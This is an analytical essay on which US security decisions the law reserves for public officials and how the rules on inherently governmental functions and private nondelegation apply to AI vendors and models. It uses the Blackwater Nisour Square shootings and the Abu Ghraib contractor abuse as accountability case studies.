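# Which security decisions should never be delegated to AI vendors or their models

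## Work that United States law reserves for government officials

In United States law, an inherently governmental function is work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. An agency may hire a company to clean its offices or draft its reports, but not to command troops or control a prosecution. The rule is part of procurement law, which consists of the statutes, regulations and guidance on what the government buys and how. The people who apply it day to day are mostly program managers and contracting officers.

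The rule matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because agencies now buy AI that helps choose military targets, put people on watchlists and rank threats. Its drafters had human contractors in mind, and for decades they worried mainly that the government did too much work itself.

### From the 1955 bulletin to the 2011 policy letter

The practice of reserving work for government officials developed as an exception to a policy of buying from business. In 1953 a House subcommittee reported that the government's own commercial activities threatened private industry. Two years later the Bureau of the Budget, the predecessor of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued a bulletin under which the government "will not start or carry on any commercial activity" if it could buy the same thing through ordinary business channels. According to *The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act and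 Circular A-76* (Halchin, 2007), President Johnson's administration made the policy permanent in 1966 as Circular A-76, which told agencies how to choose between doing work themselves and buying it, but OMB did not add an express policy of keeping governmental functions in-house until 1979.

Congress meant the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, first titled the Freedom from Government Competition Act, to push agencies to put their commercial work up for competition, which they had largely failed to do. The Act requires agencies to publish yearly lists of the work their employees do that companies could do instead. *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service survey, says that Congress defined inherently governmental functions to contrast them with commercial ones. The main statutory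 definition is therefore something of a by-product that marks what agencies may leave off their lists of outsourcing candidates.

OMB rewrote the circular in 2003 and required agencies from then on to classify everything their staff did as either commercial or inherently governmental. By the end of that decade the concern had reversed, and President Obama wrote in a March 2009 memorandum that the line between the two had blurred and that contractors might be doing reserved work. Congress had already ordered OMB to produce a single definition. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), the part of OMB that sets purchasing policy, responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which is still the fullest statement of the rule.

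Some 30,000 people sent OFPP a form letter asking it to widen the category of work reserved for government officials and to add all security functions and intelligence activities. OFPP kept the FAIR Act definition but added combat, and some security work connected with combat, to its list of examples. It mistakenly addressed its policy letter only to civilian agencies. A correction in the Federal Register (2012), under the same title, made clear that the policy also covers defense agencies; without it, the policy letter would have little bearing on military targeting.

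### What the FAIR Act definition covers

The FAIR Act reserves work for federal employees if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that they have to do it. That definition is nearly circular on its own, but the Act adds that it includes functions that require discretion in applying federal authority or value judgments in making the government's decisions. An officer who decides whether to admit a traveler exercises discretion. An official who decides how many innocent travelers it is worth stopping to catch one dangerous one makes a value judgment, even if that official never meets a traveler.

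The Act then names five kinds of act, as examples and not as a complete list:

- binding the United States to do or not do something, whether by contract, regulation, order or other means;
- determining, protecting or advancing the country's interests through military or diplomatic action, court proceedings, contract management and the like;
- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
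- appointing, directing or controlling federal officers and employees;
- exerting ultimate control over federal property and money.

Security decisions easily fall under these headings. Attacking a person is military action and takes a life, and refusing to let someone board an aircraft affects that person's liberty.

Two exclusions narrow the category. The first covers routine internal work, such as mail, housekeeping, warehouses, vehicle fleets and even building security. The second covers gathering information and giving officials advice, opinions, recommendations or ideas. The exclusion for advice matters much more for AI, because a suggested target, a possible name match and a risk score can all be treated as recommendations. On a plain reading, a company may supply any of them, and the reserved act begins when an official decides what to do with the result. OFPP's tests for functions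 that appear on no list address the harder question of how much of the decision must be left to the official.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-76 Revised* (2003) defines the reserved work slightly differently from the FAIR Act. It requires the work to involve "substantial discretion", where the Act requires only discretion, and it lists four acts instead of five, omitting the one about appointing and directing federal employees. The Congressional Research Service thought the two core definitions were arguably much the same. That seems right for most cases, though an agency that wanted to contract out a borderline task would probably rely on the word "substantial".

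The circular also requires agencies to weigh how likely a contractor is to use force, especially deadly force, and whether this might happen in public or in relatively uncontrolled places. It permits contracts for guards, convoy security and the running of prisons, whether or not the contractors carry weapons.

### Three classes of work

OFPP placed two further classes beside the reserved one, and both are open to contractors under conditions.

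| Class | Who may do the work | What the agency must do | Examples from the policy letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently governmental function | Federal employees only | Keep it out of every contract | Command of military forces; combat; direction and control of intelligence operations |
| Closely associated function | Employees or contractors | Consider employees first; supervise contractors more closely | Drafting policy options; legal advice to officials; prisoner transport |
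| Critical function | Employees or contractors | Keep enough skilled staff to stay in control of the mission | Analyzing burdensome areas of tax law for the office that represents taxpayers |

Appendix A of the letter lists 24 examples of reserved work, several of them about security. They include combat and military command, especially the leadership of military personnel in combat and combat support roles. Security work is reserved when it directly supports combat as part of a larger armed force, when the responsible official sees significant potential for it to turn into combat, or when it reinforces others who are already fighting. Contractors may still defend themselves and others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The list also includes criminal investigations and hearings on security clearances or matters of personal reputation.

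The intelligence entry covers only the direction and control of intelligence and counter-intelligence operations. The form letter's request to add all intelligence activities did not succeed, so a contractor who collects or analyzes information is not necessarily doing reserved work. OFPP also cautioned that one function usually contains many different kinds of tasks. In choosing a supplier, for example, only an official may award the contract, but a contractor may write the technical evaluation, and filing the papers is neither reserved nor closely associated work. Whether "targeting" or "watchlisting" is inherently governmental likewise depends on the specific task.

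A closely associated function is work that contractors may do but that is close enough to the reserved category to risk becoming part of it. An agency that uses contractors for such work must set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract and establish in advance a process for oversight and, where necessary, final approval by an official. It must also assign enough qualified employees, address conflicts of interest, and label contractors' work that outsiders might mistake for the government's. By statute, the Department of Defense has the stricter duty of minimizing its reliance on contractors for these functions as far as practicable.

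The critical class addresses a different risk, that an agency may lose the ability to carry out its own mission. OFPP declined to list critical functions because they vary by agency and over time. An agency needs enough trained employees to understand its requirements, formulate alternatives and manage the contractor's product, and it must be able to continue operating if the contractor defaults. If an agency came to depend on a single company's software to screen travelers, the screening would very likely count as critical, and the agency would have to ask whether its own staff could continue it without that company.

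### The missing entry for combat

Contracting officers rely mostly on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and its list of work reserved for officials is older than the policy letter. OFPP announced in 2011 that it would have the regulation changed to match the letter. The version of the FAR's *7.503 Policy* effective March 13, 2026, still has 20 entries on its list. They include command of military forces and the direction and control of intelligence operations, but not combat or security work connected with combat.

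The government has been overhauling the FAR to shorten it, but the list still has no entry for combat. The law firm Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025) compares the codified and overhaul texts as of September 4, 2025, and shows that the drafters reworded the list line by line, for example changing "the command of" to "commanding", but added nothing of substance. They also removed the subpart that had applied Circular A-76, although the *FAR Overhaul* text still includes determining whether functions are inherently governmental among the purposes of Part 7.

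Agencies may not hire companies to fight, even though the FAR list omits combat. The list is expressly incomplete, all contracts for inherently governmental functions are banned, and combat clearly fits the statutory definition of such a function. But the omission does affect routine checks, because an official who compares a proposed contract with the FAR list alone will find nothing on combat or the security work around it. The official has to know about a 2011 guidance document to find those entries.

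OMB's policy letter appears to still be in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (January 2026) treats OMB's definition as current, and no notice withdrawing the letter is publicly known. This is fairly good evidence but not proof. OMB could also replace the letter without Congress, as it did in 2003 when the revised circular superseded an earlier policy letter on the same subject. The FAIR Act definition is safer to rely on because only Congress can change it.

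### Who enforces the rule

Nobody outside the government can enforce the policy letter in court, because the Office of Federal Procurement Policy specified that it creates no enforceable right and gives no ground for challenging an agency's action or inaction. OMB put a similar clause in Circular A-76, with an exception for the circular's own challenge procedures. Constitutional litigation may not help much either. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2014 that even if a court found a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be free to contract it out.

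Enforcement therefore falls to the agencies and to OMB. Before an agency asks for bids, the agency head or a designated official must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. The Federal Acquisition Regulation directs whoever makes the determination to give most attention to whether the facts restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. This test is sensible, but the agency that wants the contract applies it. OMB officials may review and modify the determination, and the text does not limit them to making it stricter.

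The FAIR Act inventories might have provided an outside check, but the Congressional Research Service describes them as "dated and sporadic" in practice and gives the Pentagon's last inventory report as fiscal year 2017. Even timely inventories would be of limited use here because they cover work that government employees do, so they would not show a contractor who had gradually taken on reserved work.

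A separate inventory covers service contracts at civilian agencies, typically about 80,000 of them worth $150,000 or more. By law, each agency must review its entries and make sure that no contractor is performing an inherently governmental function. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs much of the government's common purchasing, reported in a set of legislative proposals that about 55 agencies take part each year. The agencies typically report no concerns, and over the years they have moved only a few functions back to federal staff. GSA concluded that the reports were not worth the effort and asked Congress to end them but keep the duty to review.

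Nearly all the agencies' reports are favorable. This could be because violations are rare, or because agencies seldom find fault with arrangements they chose and depend on. The reports are not enough to tell which, because the agencies assess themselves. I would put little weight on them as evidence that officials are still doing the work the law reserves for them.

### The freeze on competitions and the 2025 privatization memo

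Since 2009 Congress has also restricted A-76 competitions, the main procedure for moving federal jobs to companies. An agency describes a piece of work, its own staff and private firms each propose to do it, and the agency compares the costs. The procedure lost favor in the 2000s, and an independent review found that it had contributed to the problems at Walter Reed Army Medical Center between 2001 and 2007. In the appropriations act for fiscal year 2009, Congress barred agencies from spending money on these competitions. It has enacted similar bans since, and the latest that the Congressional Research Service names is in the 2024 act. Congress also suspended the Pentagon's competitions, pending a review, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010. That suspension was evidently still law in June 2026, when Representative Mace (2026) proposed to repeal it in *Amendment to H.R. 8800*.

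These limits protect existing federal jobs more than they protect public decisions. Under the Office of Management and Budget's circular, an agency needs no competition before it hires a company to meet a new requirement or to take on a separable expansion of work that federal employees already do. An agency that buys a tool for a task its employees have never done would ordinarily need no competition, so the freeze would not slow the purchase.

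Meanwhile, the Pentagon's leadership has pushed toward contracting. According to the Congressional Research Service, an April 2025 memo from the Deputy Secretary of Defense on reducing redundant or non-essential functions included the guiding principle that anything outside the inherently governmental category "should be prioritized for privatization". Some commentators expect this to affect amenities such as base grocery stores. Read literally, though, the principle also covers closely associated and critical functions, where OFPP wanted caution and the department has a statutory duty to limit its reliance on contractors. The memo cannot repeal that duty, but it makes classification more important, because a task left out of the reserved category becomes a candidate for privatization instead of a task to watch.

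### Delegating to a vendor and delegating to a model

An AI vendor is a private company that supplies AI to an agency. It usually provides a model, which is a trained program that turns data into an output such as a score or a suggested match, and a platform, which is the software that feeds data to the model and shows the results to a user. The vendor may also send engineers to configure and run the system. It usually supplies updates too, which can change the model or the platform long after an official approved the purchase.

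Under such a contract, officials can delegate a decision to the vendor or to a model. Delegation to a vendor happens when the company's staff, directly or through their design choices, settle a matter that officials are charged with settling. For example, if a vendor's engineer sets the score above which a traveler's name goes forward for review, the engineer has decided who comes under suspicion, even if an official later studies each of those names carefully. Delegation to a model happens when its output settles the matter without an official's independent judgment, whoever built the model. An agency that wrote its own software and employed no contractor would still be delegating in this sense if its officials approved whatever appeared on the screen.

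The rule on inherently governmental functions applies most directly to vendors because its operative ban is on contracts. The reasons given by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) also concern contractors, who may have motives besides the public interest and may not be subject to the management controls that bind federal employees. A model built in-house raises neither problem in that form. But OFPP opened its guidelines with a policy broader than the ban, that government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". An official who passes along a model's answer without examining it fails that standard, whether a company or the government built the model.

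The two problems therefore need different remedies. An agency can correct delegation to a vendor by having an accountable official, rather than the engineer, choose the threshold, but a hurried reviewer will still have no time to question the output. Only replacing the reviewer with a careful one leaves the threshold where the engineer set it, and the vendor's next update may move it again.

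## Reasons for keeping a decision with a public official

The 2011 policy letter was based on managerial worries, but there are older arguments for reserving decisions to public officials, from constitutional law, political philosophy and the ethics of blame. Some of these count only against delegating a decision to a company, so an agency could accept them and still delegate the same decision to software it wrote itself. All of them are open to the objection that the company or the machine might decide better.

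### Constitutional limits on private power

The main constitutional rule is the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving unsupervised public power to anyone outside government. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A federal statute had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with more than half of the miners, set maximum working hours. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages. Producers who objected had to comply or pay a punitive tax.

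The Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It relied on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Court reasoned that an official body is "presumptively disinterested", whereas these coal companies were making rules for their own competitors. It added that regulating coal mining is "necessarily a governmental function", even though mining itself is a private activity.

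Congress then rewrote the statute so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Coal companies could influence prices in their own industry as long as a public body made the final decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), these two cases still define the basic doctrine.

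In the Amtrak case, the Supreme Court (2015) had to decide whether Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, counted as private. A 2008 law required Amtrak to write performance standards jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration. The standards limited the delays that freight railroads could cause on the tracks they share with Amtrak, and Amtrak's conductors decided who was responsible for each delay. The freight railroads sued. Amtrak is not a government agency under federal statute, but the Court looked at who controls it in practice. The Secretary of Transportation holds most of its stock, the President appoints most of its board, and Congress prescribes some of its routes. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose and sent the case back. An ordinary AI vendor, with its own shareholders and other customers, would be private on almost any reading of that test.

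Back in the lower court, the freight railroads won on a different ground. The D.C. Circuit (2016) held that the law denied them due process by "authorizing an economically self-interested actor to regulate its competitors", even though the actor was part of the government. The eventual remedy was modest. According to Justia's summary of *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018), the court removed a clause that could have let an arbitrator impose Amtrak's preferred standards, so that no standard could take effect without a neutral agency's approval. Self-interest is therefore a problem whether or not the decision-maker is private, and an AI vendor could easily have it. For example, a cloud company whose model ranked cyber threats for the government might be scoring its rivals' products.

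Justice Alito, concurring in 2015, offered a broader argument. Federal officers swear an oath and hold a commission, and he saw good reason to think that only someone who has sworn the oath can exercise significant federal authority. Taken literally, this would exclude both vendors and models, since neither takes an oath. But Alito wrote only for himself, and his argument concerned the people who run a railroad. Paul Verkuil, a scholar of administrative law, had made a related case in *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), relying partly on the constitutional rules for appointing officers.

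### The control that satisfied the Court in 2025

The most recent decision is the most relevant to AI because it concerned a private body that only gives advice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone and internet carriers to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company projects the program's costs, which help determine the percentage of revenue that every carrier must pay. That rate was 25.2% in the quarter that prompted the lawsuit. The challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax.

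In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), six of the nine justices found that the FCC had kept control. They relied on several facts:

- The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget.
- The company may not make policy, and when a rule is unclear it must ask the FCC instead of settling the point itself.
- Its revenue figures are sums of what carriers report, and it estimates costs under detailed FCC rules on who qualifies and for how much.
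- It submits its cost projections at least 60 days before the quarter begins, and the FCC can revise them before setting the rate.
- Anyone harmed by the company's actions can have the FCC consider the matter afresh.

The challengers replied that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the projections. The Court held that this made no difference, because the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's say-so, "regardless of how freely given". The Court also doubted that a high approval rate proves much. The FCC might be inattentive, but it might instead have settled disagreements with the company informally beforehand, or the company's task might be so narrow that there was little to dispute.

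The private nondelegation doctrine sets a low bar for AI. An agency does not violate it merely by accepting 99% of a vendor's recommendations. But the ruling may protect vendors less than it first appears, because the FCC's company mostly did arithmetic and made estimates under rules others had written. A vendor that chooses which facts make a traveler suspicious has a much broader role, and the Court did not have to decide whether an agency's approval alone would be enough in that situation.

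Two concurring opinions suggest that the doctrine will be even weaker in security cases. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that limits on delegation have played an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. He was discussing power that Congress gives to the President, so his point applies to companies only by analogy. Justice Jackson doubted that a separate private nondelegation doctrine exists, because she found nothing in the Constitution's text that flatly bars private delegations.

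Lower courts disagree about whether official review can come after the private party has acted. Congress lets a private corporation enforce safety and doping rules in horseracing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The corporation can open investigations and impose fines without the FTC's prior approval, though the FTC can later reverse its sanctions. The Fifth Circuit found this "tail-end" review inadequate, partly because penalties take effect immediately unless stayed. The Sixth Circuit found it adequate, at least against a challenge to the statute as a whole. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending when the Congressional Research Service described the split in September 2026.

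Watchlisting raises the same problem. If a vendor's match kept a traveler off a flight and an official reviewed it a month later, the arrangement would resemble the one the Fifth Circuit rejected. The disagreement over later review does not extend to lethal force, because no review can restore the person killed, so an official must have control over an attack before it happens.

A successful challenge would not necessarily end the contract. According to the Congressional Research Service, a finding of improper private delegation means only that the contractor's rules cannot bind private people.

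The constitutional argument against giving government power to private parties rules out letting a vendor make the final decision. It hardly applies to a model that federal employees build and run, because no private party receives any power. Anyone harmed by such a model would have to rely on other protections, such as the right to a fair procedure.

### Acts that count as the public's own

In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), the philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that some acts have their meaning only when the state performs them. Punishment is their central example, and they extend the argument to war. A private citizen who locks a thief in a cell may inflict exactly what a court would have ordered, but the community has not condemned the thief. A private jailer therefore could not make up for the absence of a public official by doing the job better.

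One argument for keeping a decision with a public official is that whoever acts in the state's name must defer to the state's view of the public interest and not substitute a private one. On this account, deference requires a shared practice in which political leaders can step in and redirect the work as it goes along. A contract rules out part of that practice, because the contractor owes what the contract specifies and may use its own judgment about the rest.

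One objection is that an agency could write a contract letting officials redirect the company at any moment. Dorfman and Harel could accept this, but they would have to admit that the company's staff would then be working much as employees do. Their argument is therefore about control and role, and it does not obviously support a rule based on who is on the federal payroll. A second objection is that officials also have careers to protect and prejudices of their own. They do, but if they act on these, a superior can overrule or reassign them without renegotiating a contract.

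In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli points out that laws never settle every case, so the people who apply them inevitably make smaller rules of their own. She argues that those rules can bind citizens legitimately only if the people who make them act with public authorization and under public procedures. In her view, widespread privatization subjects people to the private judgment of others, which is the condition that political institutions exist to end. An AI vendor's engineer makes one of these smaller rules when setting the score at which a name goes forward, and that rule applies to every traveler.

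It is less clear whether these arguments also exclude a model. A model has no profit to pursue, and an agency can change its instructions at any time. As long as it carries out a choice that officials have actually made, it is fairly called their tool. When the instructions do not cover a case, a human subordinate can ask what the government wants or refuse an order, but a model will usually still produce an answer. If nobody examines that answer, no one has made the choice on the public's behalf. On this reading, the political argument rules out a vendor that exercises discretion and a model that fills gaps officials never considered.

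Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who had earlier studied private military companies, applies the idea of inherently governmental functions to AI in *We, the Robots?* (2021). He argues that some public decisions are legitimate only if they follow a proper process and an officeholder must answer for the result. Better output from a model would not provide either. Because this argument applies no matter who built the model, it is the clearest philosophical support for limits on software developed inside government.

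Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, argue that dependence on AI moves policymaking into procurement. The important question becomes how officials configure and deploy a tool, which they can decide through a purchase, without a vote in Congress or the public comment that federal rulemaking usually requires. Goodwin and Salem also value career civil servants for their ability to notice and report unlawful conduct. They cite a civil servant's disclosure that drew attention to the withholding of military aid to Ukraine during President Trump's first term.

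The complaint about lost public comment is weaker for targeting than for other uses, because the Administrative Procedure Act already exempts military functions from its rulemaking procedure, so the public never had a chance to comment on most targeting rules. This objection doesn't affect the point about civil servants, which is a reason not to delegate to either vendors or models. Goodwin and Salem propose that the government build its own AI tools for the long term. That would reduce its dependence on companies, but not its officials' reliance on models.

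### When nobody seems to be to blame

The third argument concerns what happens after a wrongful death or a false accusation. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, because nobody foresaw or controlled what a machine did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His reasoning runs as follows:

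1. We can fairly blame people for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The maker answers for defects, and the operator answers for using the machine in ways the maker warned against.
3. A learning machine changes its own behavior through experience, so its maker cannot fully predict what it will do.
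4. Its operator cannot predict this either, and often cannot step in soon enough.
5. So there will be harms for which we cannot fairly blame the maker or the operator.

Matthias thought that society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting harms that nobody answers for.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft bombed enemy soldiers who had surrendered, for reasons of its own and not through a malfunction. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose wrong targets, and blaming them for what it later learned would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent it out but did not choose this target, and the more independent the machine is, the less the commander's orders explain what it did. Punishing the machine would mean nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that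 fighting justly requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

Philosophers have disputed each step of this argument. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for what machines do. We hold generals responsible for their soldiers because they are in command, even though they don't control each soldier's movements, and he argues that this kind of control can extend to machines. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard denies that there is a puzzle, because a machine that makes genuine decisions is an agent and can bear responsibility itself, and otherwise what it does comes from the people who designed and deployed it.

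In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to other engineered products, for which society decides how much risk of failure is tolerable. They would blame a regulator for setting the tolerance recklessly, a maker for failing to meet it, and a commander for using the weapon outside its limits. If everyone has done their part and someone still dies, the death may be nobody's fault, as with some deaths on a well-built bridge. By this reasoning, an agency that knows a system's error rate when buying it is responsible for accepting that rate.

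These replies seem to me mostly right about the decision to deploy. The people who chose the system and decided where to use it can answer for what they knew or should have found out. The replies are less convincing about a particular death. A family that asks why their son was attacked would learn that the error rate was acceptable, which explains the policy but not why he was attacked. The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow thought, and agencies can narrow it further by recording who accepted which risks.

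Keeping an official in the process does not automatically close the gap in responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over an automated system. An analyst with a few seconds to approve a recommendation could easily end up in this position. The argument from blame supports reserving a decision for an official only if the official has enough information and time to be fairly held responsible.

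This argument applies mainly to models, including those that agencies build themselves. If a contractor's employee shoots a bystander, we can blame that person in the ordinary way, although suing the employer has often been difficult.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Suppose that 10 of every 100 people whom officials identify as combatants are civilians, and that a machine with the same information would be wrong about only 4. Requiring the official's judgment would then endanger six more civilians for every 100 identifications. This is a serious argument against the requirement, since those six people would gain little from knowing that an officeholder had made the mistake. The same reasoning would favor giving the decision to a company whose analysts were better trained than the government's.

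Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. This was a prediction rather than a result from battle, but AI has advanced enormously since then, and it would be unwise to rest the case for human officials on the hope that machines will remain worse.

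Some evidence comes from bail, a civilian decision. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City bail cases and compared it with the judges. Their simulation suggested that the model could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Bail differs greatly from targeting, however, because courts learn whether a released defendant came back, while a military often never learns whether the person it killed was a combatant.

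Officials also escape blame, which strengthens the accuracy argument. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a bomber. That December, the Pentagon said it would discipline no one. If keeping a decision with an official leads to more errors and no one is held accountable for them, the public seems to gain little.

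Accuracy does not overcome the constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court did not consider in 1936 whether the coal producers had chosen sensible wages and hours, and even excellent rules would have had the same defect. Still, after *Consumers' Research*, an agency may follow an accurate adviser nearly all the time, provided that the adviser's recommendation has no force until the agency approves it.

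The political argument is harder to answer with evidence of accuracy, because someone must first decide what counts as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly counted missed court dates, but a judge might reasonably care about other things too, such as a defendant's job or children. In targeting, a machine could be more accurate than an officer about whether a man is carrying a rifle, but there is no record for checking its answer about how many bystanders' deaths an attack is worth. The FAIR Act reserves value judgments of this kind for government employees, and a low error rate is no reason to give them to a vendor or a model.

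Accuracy matters much more on factual questions. If careful tests under realistic conditions showed that a system identified people substantially better than officers did, a rule that officers must do it unaided would preserve the decision's public character but cause more deaths. Dorfman and Harel's argument does not establish how many lives that character is worth, and I doubt it is worth many. Officials would do better to use the system for identification while deciding for themselves what error rate to accept and whether to attack. They would also need error rates from someone other than the vendor, which has an interest in the result.

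## Private military contractors: what went wrong and who answered for it

A contractor's employee who kills or abuses someone is usually easy to blame, but in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that blame seldom led to a lasting judgment. Prosecutors needed seven years to convict the guards who shot civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square, and a president later pardoned them. Three former prisoners of Abu Ghraib spent 16 years in court before a jury awarded them $42 million, and an appeals court overturned the award in August 2026. Much of the law that came out of these wars would also apply to a lawsuit against an AI vendor.

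### Nisour Square

Blackwater, a private security company, guarded American diplomats in Baghdad under a contract with the State Department. On September 16, 2007, a car bomb exploded near a diplomat it was protecting. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slatten* (2017), a support team called Raven 23 was ordered to meet the main team at a checkpoint, but its shift leader ignored the order and took four armored vehicles to Nisour Square, a traffic circle he intended to lock down.

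The guards and Iraqi police stopped all traffic. Two or three minutes later, a shot from the convoy hit the driver of a white Kia sedan in the forehead. A Blackwater analyst had warned days earlier that insurgents might use a car of that type as a bomb. Two Iraqi police officers signaled to the convoy to stop shooting, but the Kia rolled forward and the guards fired on it heavily with bullets and grenades. They then shot people who were looking for cover or trying to escape. One guard reported incoming fire over the radio, though others in the convoy could find no threat. According to the Justice Department, seven of the team's 19 members fired their weapons. They killed 14 unarmed civilians, including boys aged 9 and 11, and wounded at least 17 other people.

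No court clearly had jurisdiction to try the guards. The American-led authority that governed Iraq until 2004 had exempted contractors from Iraqi legal process for work under their contracts, and its order was still in force. American military courts had once tried civilians who accompanied the armed forces abroad, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in rulings in 1957 and 1960 because it denied civilians their constitutional rights. Most federal criminal statutes do not apply overseas.

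Congress had partly filled this gap with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000, which let federal courts try civilians who worked abroad for the Defense Department or its contractors. The interrogators at Abu Ghraib worked under an Interior Department contract, so in 2004 Congress extended the act to other agencies' contractors, but only to the extent that their employment "relates to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas".

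Blackwater's guards argued that protecting diplomats was the State Department's mission. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because by 2007 the military was also trying to rebuild Iraq's government and economy, and the diplomats were helping. The Supreme Court declined to review the question in 2018. The D.C. Circuit read the statute broadly, but a contractor could still fall outside it in a country where American diplomats work and the military has no mission.

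The government also damaged its own case. Just after the shootings, State Department officials required the guards to give statements, and prosecutors may not use compelled statements against the people who made them. A judge dismissed the charges in 2009 because the statements had tainted the evidence. After an appeals court ordered a closer review of the taint, new prosecutors took the case to a new grand jury. In October 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other guards of manslaughter and firearms offenses.

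On appeal in 2017, the court found the mandatory 30-year terms for the three men unconstitutionally harsh. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten, whose jury had not heard another guard's admission that he had fired first. A second jury could not agree on a verdict, and a third convicted him. He received a life sentence, RFE/RL reported. The other three received new terms of 180, 168 and 151 months, according to HSToday (2019).

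President Trump pardoned all four men on December 22, 2020. The White House (2020) cited their military service and the support of several members of Congress and of Pete Hegseth, who later became Secretary of Defense. It added that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. Human rights experts quoted by UN News (2020) said the pardons violated American obligations under international law.

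The pardons are weak evidence against contracting. Trump had also pardoned two Army officers in murder cases from Afghanistan in 2019, so government employment would not have guaranteed a different outcome. The difficulty over jurisdiction is better evidence, because soldiers who fired on the same crowd would clearly have been subject to court-martial.

Prosecutors never charged Blackwater itself over the shootings. The company settled lawsuits by Iraqi victims on confidential terms, so no court decided what it owed them.

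### Abu Ghraib

The American military took over Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, in 2003 and did not have enough interrogators, so the government hired CACI, a Virginia company, to supply more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Interagency Contracting* (2005) that officials had ordered the interrogators through an existing contract for information technology, which did not cover such work. The office also found that CACI had taken over parts of the purchasing process that officials normally handle.

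The Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) summarizes the evidence about what happened next. CACI's own communications show that it doubted whether many of the people it hired were qualified. The interrogators formally reported to military officers, but the military did not supervise them adequately, and in this "command vacuum" they directed military police officers on interrogation tactics. Between October and December 2003, they told the military police to abuse prisoners to make them talk. The three men who later won at trial had suffered sexual assault, attacks by dogs, forced nudity and threats to their families, though they did not allege that CACI's employees had touched them. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse in October and did nothing to stop it.

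Army investigators had found much the same in 2004. Major General Antonio Taguba concluded that one CACI interrogator clearly knew his instructions to military police amounted to physical abuse. Major General George Fay found no credible oversight of the contract at the prison, and his witnesses disagreed about whether soldiers supervised the contractors or the reverse. The Army's inspector general reported that 11 of 31 contract interrogators had no formal training in military interrogation.

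Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers. Prosecutors charged no CACI employees, probably in part because the jurisdiction law did not yet clearly cover an Interior Department contractor. The military police, at the bottom of the chain, went to prison for abuse that contractors had allegedly encouraged.

### The shortages contractors filled

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found in *In re KBR Inc Burn Pit Litigation* that the size of the operations in Iraq and Afghanistan had made contractors necessary. Evidence in the Blackwater case supports this. An Army colonel testified that once Blackwater took over most escorts for diplomats, the military could send platoons back to developing Iraq's security forces. Blackwater's employees also trained Army escorts and helped military units in trouble during firefights.

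Blackwater was very good at protecting diplomats, the job the State Department had hired it to do. Its founder, Erik Prince, told a House committee in October 2007 that nobody under its protection had been killed or seriously injured. The committee's staff had counted 195 incidents since 2005 in which Blackwater's guards fired their weapons, and the guards had fired first in more than 80% of them. Both facts are consistent with a contract that rewards keeping diplomats safe and gives little weight to bystanders. A vendor would have a similar incentive if its screening tool had to catch dangerous travelers but had no limit on false alarms.

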